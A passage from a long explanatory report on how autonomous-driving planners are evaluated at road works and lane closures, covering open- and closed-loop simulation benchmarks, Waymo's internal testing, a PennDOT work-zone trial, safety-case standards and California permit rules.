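The study shows how a fair comparison with human drivers could work, because everyone met the same closures. But its 33 drivers were all between 18 and 34, the coned area was only eight metres long, and the researchers deliberately introduced some of the hazards, so it can't provide the missing human failure rate for freeway closures.

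### From a good path to good driving

An open-loop test scores each path from the position of the recorded car, so small errors can't build up from one path to the next. Suppose a planner drifts 20 centimetres to the right every second. After five seconds its path is one metre off, which gets full marks on the RFS at 25 mph. If the car drove this way without correcting, it would be two metres off after ten seconds and among the cones. Another planner might make the same initial error and then steer back, but both would get the same score.

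Other drivers in a recording don't react to the planned path. At a lane closure, someone in the next lane may have left a gap because the recorded car signalled early. A planner that moves over later can still get credit for using that gap, even though the other driver might not have left it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they chose an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation costs too much.

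Wagner and colleagues compared their score, which rates several paths, with closed-loop results for the same scenes in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59. For distance to the recorded path, the correlation was −0.45, negative because a smaller distance is better. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for about 35 per cent and 20 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results. Rating several paths is clearly an improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Xu and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison for the RFS. They showed that the RFS rises when a model gets more cameras or more relevant training, which is reassuring but a much less demanding test.

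Seo and Joa ran open-loop and closed-loop tests of Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. The open-loop column shows the change in an error based on the distance between the planned and recorded paths. In the closed-loop test, a drive passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

| Influence of the written reasoning | Open-loop error | Closed-loop drives passed | Collisions the car caused |
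|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 252 of 300 | 13 |
| None | 3.3% lower | 243 of 300 | 21 |
| Half | 10.3% lower | 254 of 300 | 10 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 16.5% lower | 262 of 300 | 7 |

The version with the lowest open-loop error also drove best in the closed-loop test. But removing the reasoning improved the open-loop result while seeming to worsen the closed-loop one. That closed-loop difference was nine passes, which could easily be chance with one drive per scene, so this is only weak evidence that the two tests can give conflicting results.

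Open-loop tests can still reveal specific weaknesses with little effort. *Fail2Drive* (2026) reports that the developers of the planner PlanT 2.0 used them to discover that it was oversensitive to construction cones. Closed-loop tests later confirmed this when the planner swerved widely around a single mailbox placed like a cone. Recordings can also become closed-loop tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, Dash2Sim reconstructs road works from dashcam videos at real-world scale so that a planner can drive through them.

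### Why these are not Waymo's scores

The scores in this section come from research models, not the system in Waymo's taxis. These models work from camera images, without the taxis' other sensors, HD map, onboard check or remote assistance. Waymo also has far more driving data than the 2,037 training recordings it released. Even Waymo's own baseline uses no past camera images and none of the company's internal driving data.

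The deployed system would probably do better than the research models on most of these scenes, but that doesn't show how it would handle a closure its software fails to recognise. Waymo's search method also makes such closures less likely to be in the dataset.

The 8.13 for the recorded paths is the closest thing to a score for Waymo's own driving, but it mixes manual driving with autonomous driving by software that Waymo may since have replaced. Xu and colleagues do not score the two kinds of driving separately, though Waymo could. Waymo could also run its current software on the same 1,505 test scenes, using the lidar data and maps it presumably kept, but the paper reports no such result.

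## Closed-loop simulation of work zones and unfamiliar obstacles

In a closed-loop simulation, a planner's small errors can build up until the car hits something. Several research groups have built closed-loop tests with road works and unfamiliar obstacles. Planners that score above 90 out of 100 on ordinary simulated roads do far worse on these tests, even when they receive the exact position of every cone.

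### How a closed-loop score works

Many of the tests run in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuPlan scores each scene. The score falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable road, drives against the traffic or stands still for too long. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of progress along the route, keeping to the speed limit, comfort (limits on how sharply the car accelerates or brakes) and time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed speed or direction.

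Suppose that progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, the speed limit 4 and comfort 2. A car creeps past a lane closure, covers 60 per cent of the expected distance and brakes too sharply once, but does everything else well:

(5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 16 = 0.75

It scores 75 out of 100, or 0 if it also cuts through a lane that doesn't count as drivable. An average of 50 can therefore mean mediocre driving in every scene, or perfect driving in half the scenes and complete failure in the rest.

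Tests in the simulator CARLA usually report a "driving score", which *LEAD* (2025) defines as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that has one collision and completes 80 per cent of its route scores 48. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes the car completes without a serious infraction.

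Most nuPlan tests use privileged planning, in which the planner receives the map and the true positions of objects. These tests measure only planning, so a low score can't result from a camera missing a cone. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) measured the effect of this information in CARLA. The planner PLUTO had a driving score of 64.7 with true positions and 61.4 with features that a neural network extracted from camera images. Giving true positions to VAD, a camera-based model, raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8. These differences are small, but perfect perception would probably matter more on a real road, where cones can be dirty, hidden or badly lit.

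The scoring software can also distort results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, the most widely used CARLA test for end-to-end models. Its standard controller often replaces the model's steering with a gentler angle towards the next point on the route, which can cancel a swerve around an obstacle. With this override turned off on a ten-route subset, the score of UniAD, a well-known model, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A dummy driver that ignored all sensor data and followed the route at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6. Bench2Drive's comfort measure mainly reflected how long a car stood still.

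### Work zones rebuilt from dashcam videos

The most relevant closed-loop test for Waymo's problem is ROADWork4D, which Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, built from the dashcam videos in the ROADWork dataset. Their method turns a video into a simulated scene like this:

1. Software matches the video with street-level panoramas taken at known positions. This gives the car's path in metres, which is hard to work out from a single forward-facing camera.
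2. It estimates the distance of everything in the picture, then tracks the cones, signs, vehicles and people and places them in three dimensions.
3. It lays the scene over a map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain.
4. It replays the human driver's path in nuPlan. If that path scores above 90, the scene qualifies for closed-loop testing.

The reconstruction worked for 4,244 of the 4,375 videos, and 2,201 scenes from 17 American cities passed the replay. The researchers set 1,689 aside for training and tested planners for 15 seconds on each of the other 512.

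The tests covered three kinds of planner. The learned planners had been trained on a million ordinary nuPlan scenarios but no scenes from ROADWork4D. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre lines of mapped lanes. According to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), it generates 15 possible paths by combining five speeds with three sideways positions (on the centre line or one metre to either side). It then simulates them all, picks the best and brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds. The hybrid planner adds a rule-based safety check to the learned planner Pluto.

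In the non-reactive test, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive test, they follow a simple rule that keeps them in their lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

| Planner | Type | Score, non-reactive | Collision rate | Score, reactive | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 31.3 | 39.1% |
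| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% | 59.7 | 1.6% |

The learned planners failed in different ways. Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in more than half the scenes. PlanTF rarely crashed, mainly because it made so little progress. The two versions of Pluto show the effect of adding rules most clearly, since the hybrid is the learned planner with rules added. The hybrid scored 25 points higher and had less than half as many collisions.

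PDM-Closed was safe but often got stuck. In one scene in Chicago, the human driver had steered between queuing vehicles and the work zone, but PDM-Closed barely moved. The hybrid Pluto followed much the same path as the driver, while Diffusion Planner turned into the coned-off area towards a parked truck. In Charlotte, the driver had used the oncoming lane to get past a boom lift, but PDM-Closed stopped behind the cones.

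Wrongly stopping behind the cones is much safer than driving through them, at least on a city street. On a freeway, stopping can cause a rear-end crash, so a high score earned by caution is less reassuring there.

### Staying in the open channel

The scores above are "channel-sensitive", meaning that only the mapped lanes the human driver used, and the segments connecting them, count as drivable. A car that enters the closed lane leaves the drivable area and scores zero. Normally the simulator treats every mapped lane as drivable, so a planner could drive down a closed lane without penalty as long as it hit nothing. Waymo's cars did something similar on freeways, where they entered closed lanes without a reported collision.

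Ghosh and colleagues also scored the planners with all mapped lanes allowed. In a separate run, they kept the channel rule but removed all moving traffic, leaving only the stationary work-zone objects and the map.

| Planner | Channel-sensitive | All mapped lanes allowed | No moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto, learned | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
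| PDM-Closed | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto, hybrid | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

Every planner scored higher when all lanes were allowed. The share of scenes in which the hybrid left the drivable area fell from 17.8 to 1.2 per cent, so in nearly all the scenes where it had been penalised, it had evidently stayed on the road but used a lane that the human driver had avoided. Some of those choices may have been safe. The human's route is the only one known to work, so the stricter rule also penalises a planner that finds another open lane.

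Removing the traffic changed most scores only slightly. Diffusion Planner still collided with stationary objects in 36 per cent of scenes. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the layout of the work zone is the main difficulty.

The ablation rules out traffic as the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the cones from that of the map. The planners were trained on nuPlan's detailed HD maps, and the map in these tests was much cruder. Some of them might score badly on the same streets even without road works. A third run that also removed the work-zone objects would show how much of the drop the cones cause.

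### Training on more work zones

Learned planners may do badly at road works simply because they have seen too few. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues retrained PlanTF on the reconstructed scenes. Training on a single city made it drive much further but also leave the drivable area more often. Adding more cities cut those departures by 16 per cent. With all 17 cities, its score rose almost to the 24.0 that Diffusion Planner had achieved without such training, but was still less than half of PDM-Closed's.

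The gains were larger for OneVL, an end-to-end model that takes a camera image and the car's own motion as input. Training on Los Angeles alone cut its average error over four seconds from 1.39 metres to 0.94 and improved predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities. Training on ten cities reduced the error to 0.82 metres, and adding more hardly helped. The extra cities mainly improved the part of the path more than 1.5 seconds ahead, where the model has to predict a lane shift and can't just continue its current motion.

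Training on all 3,732 available scenes cut OneVL's sideways error by 65 per cent, from 31 to 11 centimetres. Sideways position matters most in a narrow channel. But this was an open-loop result, so it is not evidence that the model could steer through the work zone without building up errors. A check against a dataset with precise positions also suggests that the reconstructed human path is itself off by about 11 centimetres, so this benchmark may not be able to measure much further improvement.

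One version of OneVL writes out its reasoning. Before training, it repeatedly generated text saying that nothing in the scene needed attention while it was passing cones and barriers. After training, its explanations mentioned the cones and barriers, but its paths were no more accurate than those of the version that produced no explanation.

### Cones added to ordinary recordings

An older nuPlan test, interPlan, starts from ordinary recorded scenes and adds obstacles. Hallgarten and colleagues created 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight kinds, including coned-off lanes, crash sites, parked vehicles and jaywalkers. A planner that gets stuck in front of the obstacle scores zero.

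None of the eight existing planners tested scored above 21 at construction zones. PDM-Closed, which scored 92 on ordinary scenes, got 18, largely because it can move only one metre to either side of the lane's centre and cannot change lanes. It can therefore get past a cone at the edge of its lane but not a closure of the whole lane. A simple rule-based planner that can change lanes scored highest, at 21, but with only ten scenarios, a three-point difference means little. Crash sites were even harder, and seven of the eight planners scored zero there.

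PDM-Closed's 53.0 on ROADWork4D isn't directly comparable with its 18 here. ROADWork4D includes many work zones that a car can pass without changing lanes, and it has no special penalty for failing to get past the obstacle.

Overall interPlan scores have risen since 2024. Le Large and colleagues reached 54.1 by combining PDM-Closed, which scored 41.2 alone, with a learned planner that scored 44.1 alone. At each step, both planners propose a path, a shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks the better of those left. If neither path passes, the car makes an emergency stop. On ordinary nuPlan scenes, the combined system had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. This arrangement resembles the onboard check in Waymo's system, although Waymo's is surely far more elaborate.

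The highest overall score in the recent papers is 57.25, which *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports for a learned planner. It is doubtful whether this beats the combination. *GRID-Planner* gives Diffusion Planner 52.9, while Le Large and colleagues give it 24.7, so the two papers may have used different scenarios or settings. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes the official interPlan scores from a separate set called InterPlan10, and the full release now has 335 scenarios. A high overall score also doesn't show that a planner can handle cones, since construction made up only an eighth of the original test.

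### Familiar obstacles and altered ones

Bench2Drive tests whole systems that work from simulated camera or lidar data. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation, such as a construction site blocking the lane. The strongest sensor-based models now have driving scores in the mid-80s or higher. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 87.0 for its own model and 97.0 for a rule-based expert that is given the true positions of everything. It also notes that Bench2Drive tests the models in the same simulated towns they train in.

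A model could therefore do well by memorising what CARLA's construction sites look like. *Fail2Drive* tests for this with 100 pairs of routes. The first route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario, and the second changes one thing, such as adding an unfamiliar obstacle or removing a warning sign. The road, traffic and everything else stay the same, so a lower score on the second route shows the effect of the change. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario.

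The researchers ran seven models three times each and reported how often they succeeded.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
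| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average drop of 22.8 per cent is relative to each model's success rate on familiar routes and equals about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it received the true position of every object, so better sensors wouldn't have prevented that drop.

Results also varied widely with the kind of change. For the four strongest models, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate fell by 7 per cent when the change affected something the car had to slow down for, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. It fell by 34 per cent when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 54 per cent when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

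When the researchers removed the main warning sign from the construction scenario, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56 in the same kind of test. PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the large sign. The models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular arrangement of objects, without learning that an object in the lane blocks it. Real crews often leave out signs and lose cones, so this would be a serious weakness on the road.

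With large obstacles of unfamiliar types, the four models scored between 11 and 23. TransFuser++, the only one with lidar, drove into obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. In one case it didn't mark the obstacle as an object. In another, it detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. All four models also drove into a wall across the road. In most versions the wall carried a photograph of a street, which can fool a camera, though a lidar would still detect a flat surface.

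The failure of TransFuser++ shows that a learned model may not avoid every solid object, even with a sensor that registers them all. TransFuser++ learned by imitating an expert in a limited set of scenarios, so Waymo's system doesn't necessarily ignore lidar in the same way.

The rule-based expert succeeded on 95 per cent of the altered routes, which mainly shows that the routes are solvable. It is weak evidence that rules generalise better, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

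### Work zones in unfamiliar towns

*WZPlanner* tests its model in new towns as well as on new obstacles. The model, BoundaryFormer++, uses camera images, with or without lidar, to draw the lane lines, the edges of the work zone and up to two possible paths. The researchers trained it on road works in two CARLA towns and tested it in four others.

The drawings were measured with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A line counts as correct if it is on average within half a metre of the real one. The version with lidar scored 0.97 for lane lines in the familiar towns and 0.50 in the new ones. Its score fell from 0.97 to 0.40 for paths and from 0.72 to 0.16 for the edges of the work zone.

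Part of this failure occurred because the model gave too little confidence to many lines it had drawn correctly. In one new town, the researchers lowered the threshold for accepting a line from 0.30 to 0.03, which raised the F1 for work-zone edges from 0.08 to 0.36 without changing the lines. A developer can adjust the threshold for a town where the correct lines are known, but a car can't do this at a closure it has never seen.

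For the closed-loop test, the researchers designed 76 work zones across six towns and ran each in three kinds of weather, which made 228 routes.

| Model | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | 64.5 | 76 | 47 |
| BoundaryFormer++, camera | 62.8 | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 3 | 261 |

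BoundaryFormer++ had the highest driving score, but SimLingo completed more routes successfully, though even it failed on more than 60 per cent. The lead in driving score could easily be due to chance. On a subset of the routes, the version of BoundaryFormer++ with lidar was about five points ahead of SimLingo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 13. It also had an advantage because it was trained on these kinds of work zone and the other two were not.

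The collision counts are hard to attribute to the learned model because both versions of BoundaryFormer++ had a separate lidar with a hand-written rule that slowed the car for anything in its path. SimLingo and TransFuser++ used their own speed control. The lidar rule may well have prevented more collisions than the drawings did.

### How much to rely on the map

A map made before road works began is wrong about which lanes are open, so researchers disagree about how closely a planner should follow it. *WZPlanner* argues for relying on it less. Older research systems switch between following the map, the painted lanes and the edge of the work zone, and they fail if they pick the wrong one. A single network that finds the open path from sensor data should avoid this failure. Some of Waymo's competitors go further and call HD maps unnecessary everywhere.

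Ghosh and colleagues argue that mapped centre lines help in normal driving but hold a planner back where cones redirect traffic. Their evidence is that Pluto, which receives centre lines as suggested paths, improved more than the other learned planners when all mapped lanes counted as drivable.

The pattern isn't consistent, however. PDM-Closed depends most on centre lines, yet it gained only 4.4 points, the least of the five. Diffusion Planner doesn't use centre lines as suggested paths the way Pluto does, yet its departures from the drivable area fell the most. The clearest evidence against following centre lines is that PDM-Closed gets stuck, both here and in interPlan.

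Planners that use rules and map structure still did best, as Ghosh and colleagues themselves report. Le Large and colleagues conclude that a system should keep the rule-based planner and add a learned one for situations the rules don't cover. Waymo takes a similar position, calling its map "another input", which its sensors can override.

Hallgarten and colleagues argue that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored well on ordinary scenes because most of them require little more than staying in lane. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners may benefit from nuPlan's simple simulated traffic, and that this advantage doesn't carry over to more realistic traffic. Learned planners have also outscored PDM-Closed outside nuPlan. In *DriveZero* (2026), a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, a test that simulates four seconds of each plan, compared with 89.1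 for PDM-Closed and 94.8 for human drivers.

NAVSIM is not a work-zone test, though. On ROADWork4D, with all moving traffic removed, PDM-Closed scored 56.4 and the best purely learned planner scored 32.2, so simple traffic can't explain the results there.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the ROADWork4D results compare rules with learning and don't test the effect of having a map. All five planners received the map, including the three learned ones that did worst. The rules probably helped mainly by rejecting paths that would hit something, and a planner can do that without a map. To measure what the map contributes, researchers would have to run the same planner with the old map, with no map, and with a map that shows the closed lane.

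In practice, the two approaches are also more similar than they appear in the argument. BoundaryFormer++ normally moves its path to the middle of the lane it has detected, but stops within 25 metres of a detected work zone. If it misses the work zone, it keeps centring its path in the ordinary lane. It doesn't need a map, but it still has to recognise the closure. Waymo's June recall report listed failure to recognise a closure as one possible cause of the freeway entries.

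### Slow cars, simple traffic and stand-in planners

Most of these simulated cars drive far more slowly than the Waymo cars that entered freeway closures. Bench2Drive's standard controller stops accelerating above 5 m/s (11 mph), and BoundaryFormer++ had a target speed of 8.9 m/s (20 mph). A car needs about 16 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 100 metres from 65 mph. A planner that only responds to a row of cones once it is 30 metres away could therefore pass the simulated test but be unable to stop in time on a freeway.

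The privileged tests also leave out perception. In interPlan and the closed-loop part of ROADWork4D, the planner can't miss a cone, so neither can reproduce a case where a car enters a work zone because it failed to recognise it. They are better suited to testing the other fault in Waymo's June recall, giving the wrong priority to different hazards. CARLA tests include sensors, but the images are computer graphics. *Fail2Drive* therefore limits its claims to comparisons within simulation and argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

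Simulated traffic makes some manoeuvres artificially hard and others artificially easy. The reactive vehicles in ROADWork4D follow lane centres and the vehicle ahead, but they don't negotiate merges or obey flaggers, and the scenes contain no traffic lights. In nuPlan's standard version, reactive vehicles don't respond to a car in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge. At a real lane closure, other drivers often leave a gap for a signalling car.

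Map errors affect ROADWork4D in particular. OpenStreetMap often has no lane widths, and in one example it shows two lanes where the video shows four. When Ghosh and colleagues checked their method on another dataset, the reconstructed scenes were three to nine metres out of place, or roughly one to two lanes. This error shifts the human's path and the cones together, so a replay of that path may still score above 90. But the map's centre line could then run through the cones even though the real lane was open, and a planner following that line would fail because of the reconstruction.

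The replay also removes some difficult scenes. A human who brakes hard for a worker, or follows a flagger's directions against the normal flow of traffic, can score below 90 despite driving correctly. Nearly half the reconstructed scenes failed the replay, some probably for reasons like these. Most of the original videos also show daytime driving in good weather, while many freeway closures happen at night.

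All the planners scored in this section are research models. Deployed software can be tested too. *Lao Siji* (2026) runs the released model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars, in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Outsiders can't do the same with Waymo's software because the company doesn't release it. Ghosh and colleagues consider it an open problem whether differences between planners on ROADWork4D predict how those planners would perform on real roads.

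## Track tests, company simulation and safety cases

Unlike outside researchers, Waymo can test its taxis' driving software in any scene it can stage, record or generate. Its published accounts describe these tests in some detail but give few results, and none for road works.

### Staged and replayed scenes

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three sources of virtual test scenes: recordings from public roads, recordings from closed courses, and scenes that engineers build entirely in simulation. Waymo also tests some new software in real cars on a closed course before release.

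*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the preparation needed to stage a dangerous scene. Waymo's staff rehearse with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They mark the last point at which a driver can brake and a line that the others must not cross, and they use mannequins where the risk to people is too high. Engineers can then alter the recording of the scene, for example by making another car faster, so that the replay calls for an emergency manoeuvre. In the same way, one staged lane closure could become dozens of tests, with a truck merging at a different moment in each.

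The replays use the car's own perception, prediction and planning software. A simulator could give this software more time to compute than it has on the road, so Waymo delays each module by a processing time that the module rarely exceeds in real driving.

Waymo also runs new software on large amounts of recorded ordinary driving, partly to find failures nobody thought to stage. This method suits the recognition fault in the June recall. Until the new software steers or brakes differently from the recorded car, it receives the same sensor data a real car would have, so a replay can show fairly reliably whether it recognises a closure. After that, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have detected from a position the recorded car never occupied.

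### Waymo's test against an attentive driver

Waymo's best-documented programme, Collision Avoidance Testing, covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light. It compares the ADS with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict, which no real driver does all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

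The model driver's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until the danger is clear. Waymo fitted the formula to data on human drivers and changes *a* to make the test more or less strict. At 30 mph, adding 0.3 seconds to *a* lets the model driver travel another four metres before reacting, which makes it easier for the ADS to outperform the model driver. Waymo uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish either value.

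Once the model driver reacts, the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the manoeuvre with the best outcome. This favours the model driver, since a real person has to choose without knowing the outcome.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict, so that good results in one group could not hide bad results in another. Waymo wanted its software to match or beat the model driver in each group, on both collisions and serious injuries, and reports that it did. But the paper gives no collision counts for either driver, so outsiders cannot tell how large the margin was.

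Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, to check that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as happened in reality. This check is sensible, but it covers only scenes in which the car can safely hit something.

Kusano and colleagues don't mention any scenarios with road works or debris. Their method also doesn't suit these hazards well, because a row of cones involves no sudden change and no conflict started by another road user. The tests covered streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph, but not freeways.

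The scoring could reward the behaviour that led to the June recall. The published rules define a collision as contact with another road user, so a car that avoids a merging truck by driving through a row of cones into an empty closed lane would succeed. The paper also leaves out the risk of a later collision with someone in that lane. Waymo has other tests and may have changed this one before opening its freeway service, but a good score on the 2022 version would be no evidence that a car stays out of work zones.

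Waymo also checked how complete its collection of scenarios was. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over and the ADS had been responding to someone else's action. The collection did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases. Kusano and colleagues argue that this process converges on a representative set, which is plausible, but they give no later count showing that the share of uncovered events fell.

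### Generated scenes

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a "world model" that generates matching camera and lidar data for hazards too rare to record and too dangerous to stage. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or change how the car drives in a recorded scene and generate what it would have encountered. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar, so Waymo could probably run its software on work-zone videos like those in ROADWork.

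Waymo's examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck blocking the road, a tumbleweed the size of a car and an elephant. None of the captions mentions a coned-off lane. Waymo's announcement also doesn't include figures for how often the software handled the generated scenes correctly. Two months after Waymo showed that it could generate a flooded scene, the San Antonio flood carried away one of its cars, which had detected the water and kept going.

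The usefulness of generated scenes also depends on how accurately the model reproduces sensor responses. Genie 3 was trained on video, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data. If the generated lidar points make flood water easier to detect than real water does, the software will pass too easily. Waymo could check this by recording a staged closure or a flooded test track, generating the same scene and comparing how its software responds to the recording and the generated version. It has not published such a comparison.

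### Public trials in Pennsylvania

The main public trial is a project run by the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) with Carnegie Mellon University, Pennsylvania State University and others. TribLive reported that PennDOT called it the first project to test automated vehicles specifically in work zones. The project has $8.4 million in federal funding and covers 17 common work-zone layouts, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. The plan was to test all 17 in simulation and on a closed track, and at least three on public roads.

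USDOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes a round of track tests with two layouts. In one, a temporary closure shifted traffic by two lanes. In the other, a temporary signal controlled a stretch of road that both directions had to share. The team tested each layout with and without a radio link between the car and equipment in the work zone, which can show how much the link helps. The goal was for the car to drive as safely as an undistracted human.

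Neither account gives a pass rate, a count of cones hit or a result for the human comparison. The USDOT account describes the track tests as a milestone and leaves the evaluation to a final report.

The project also differs from Waymo's problem because a Penn State vehicle maps each work zone in advance and the team gives that map to the Carnegie Mellon car, so the closure is no longer an unmapped hazard. The team puts transmitters on equipment and workers, and special coatings on markings and cones to make them easier to detect. Good results would support better closure data and equipment, but would be weak evidence of how a car with an old map handles ordinary cones. Runs without the radio link or the new map would be the most informative about that.

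The National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) expects connected and automated vehicles to improve work-zone safety but says their full effects are not yet understood.

### Safety cases and unknown hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller, checkable ones. For freeway closures, the top claim might be that the cars do not enter closed lanes unless staying out would be more dangerous. The supporting claims would be that the car recognises closures in time, that the planner gives them the right priority, and that the fleet receives notice of planned closures. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a high detection score, for example, supports only the claim about recognition.

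This structure makes gaps easier to find. For example, if a company treats advance information as a backup for poor recognition, it has to explain what protects workers at an unplanned closure. But a company can write a persuasive argument around the tests it happens to have, so the value of a safety case depends on who checks it and whether they can see the evidence.

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A typical example is a car misreading a row of cones. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers should test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk. They should also search for unknown ones through varied road driving, simulation and analysis, and add any they find to the known group. Since nobody can list what remains unknown,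 they also need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Waymo's review of 419 events gives a rough measure of this unknown part. If a quarter of new events are missing from the collection, the collection is far from complete for that type of event. A similar review of freeway closures would count the new layouts that had no close match among the existing tests.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole life of an autonomous product. It lists hazards and common mistakes to consider but sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. To deal with unknown hazards, it requires indicators that show when a claim in the safety case is false. One indicator could be the number of times cars enter closed lanes per 1,000 closures. The Phoenix entries in April would then have counted against the claim that the cars recognise closures, and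 Waymo would have had to fix the problem and find out why its earlier evidence had not revealed it.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, thinks Waymo's repairs have been too narrow. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he counted the June recall as the third time a quick fix had failed. The November entries strengthen his argument. He also suggested that the cars may have used closed lanes to get around queuing traffic. Waymo has not confirmed this, but a test of the fix should include a slow queue beside an empty closed lane.

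### What California requires

The California rules approved in April 2026 make a safety case part of the permit process. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines what it must contain, including a description of the company's testing. That description "may include" how the testing covers known and unknown unsafe scenarios, so the wording does not require this. Companies submit a description of the safety case and its evidence, and the department can consult outside experts when reviewing it.

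A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a driverless service with ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's summary. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 25,000 test miles for major changes to a permit, such as adding a new type of road. Companies must also certify that they continually update their maps as roads change, using reliable public information where appropriate.

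These distances can reveal a system that isn't ready, but they are far too short to measure rare failures. Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. By Waymo's estimate, that distance would include about 16 miles of difficult scenes. If one mile in 1,000 passes a lane closure, it would include 50 closures, and passing all 50 without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 6 per cent.

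The department can restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area, road types or weather conditions, or require a test driver in the car. It can do so immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The department used this power in November.

Police began issuing notices for traffic violations in July 2026. These notices give the department some information that does not depend on a company detecting its own mistakes. The company must pass each notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that the effect will depend on how regulators use this information.

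### Evidence that a fix works

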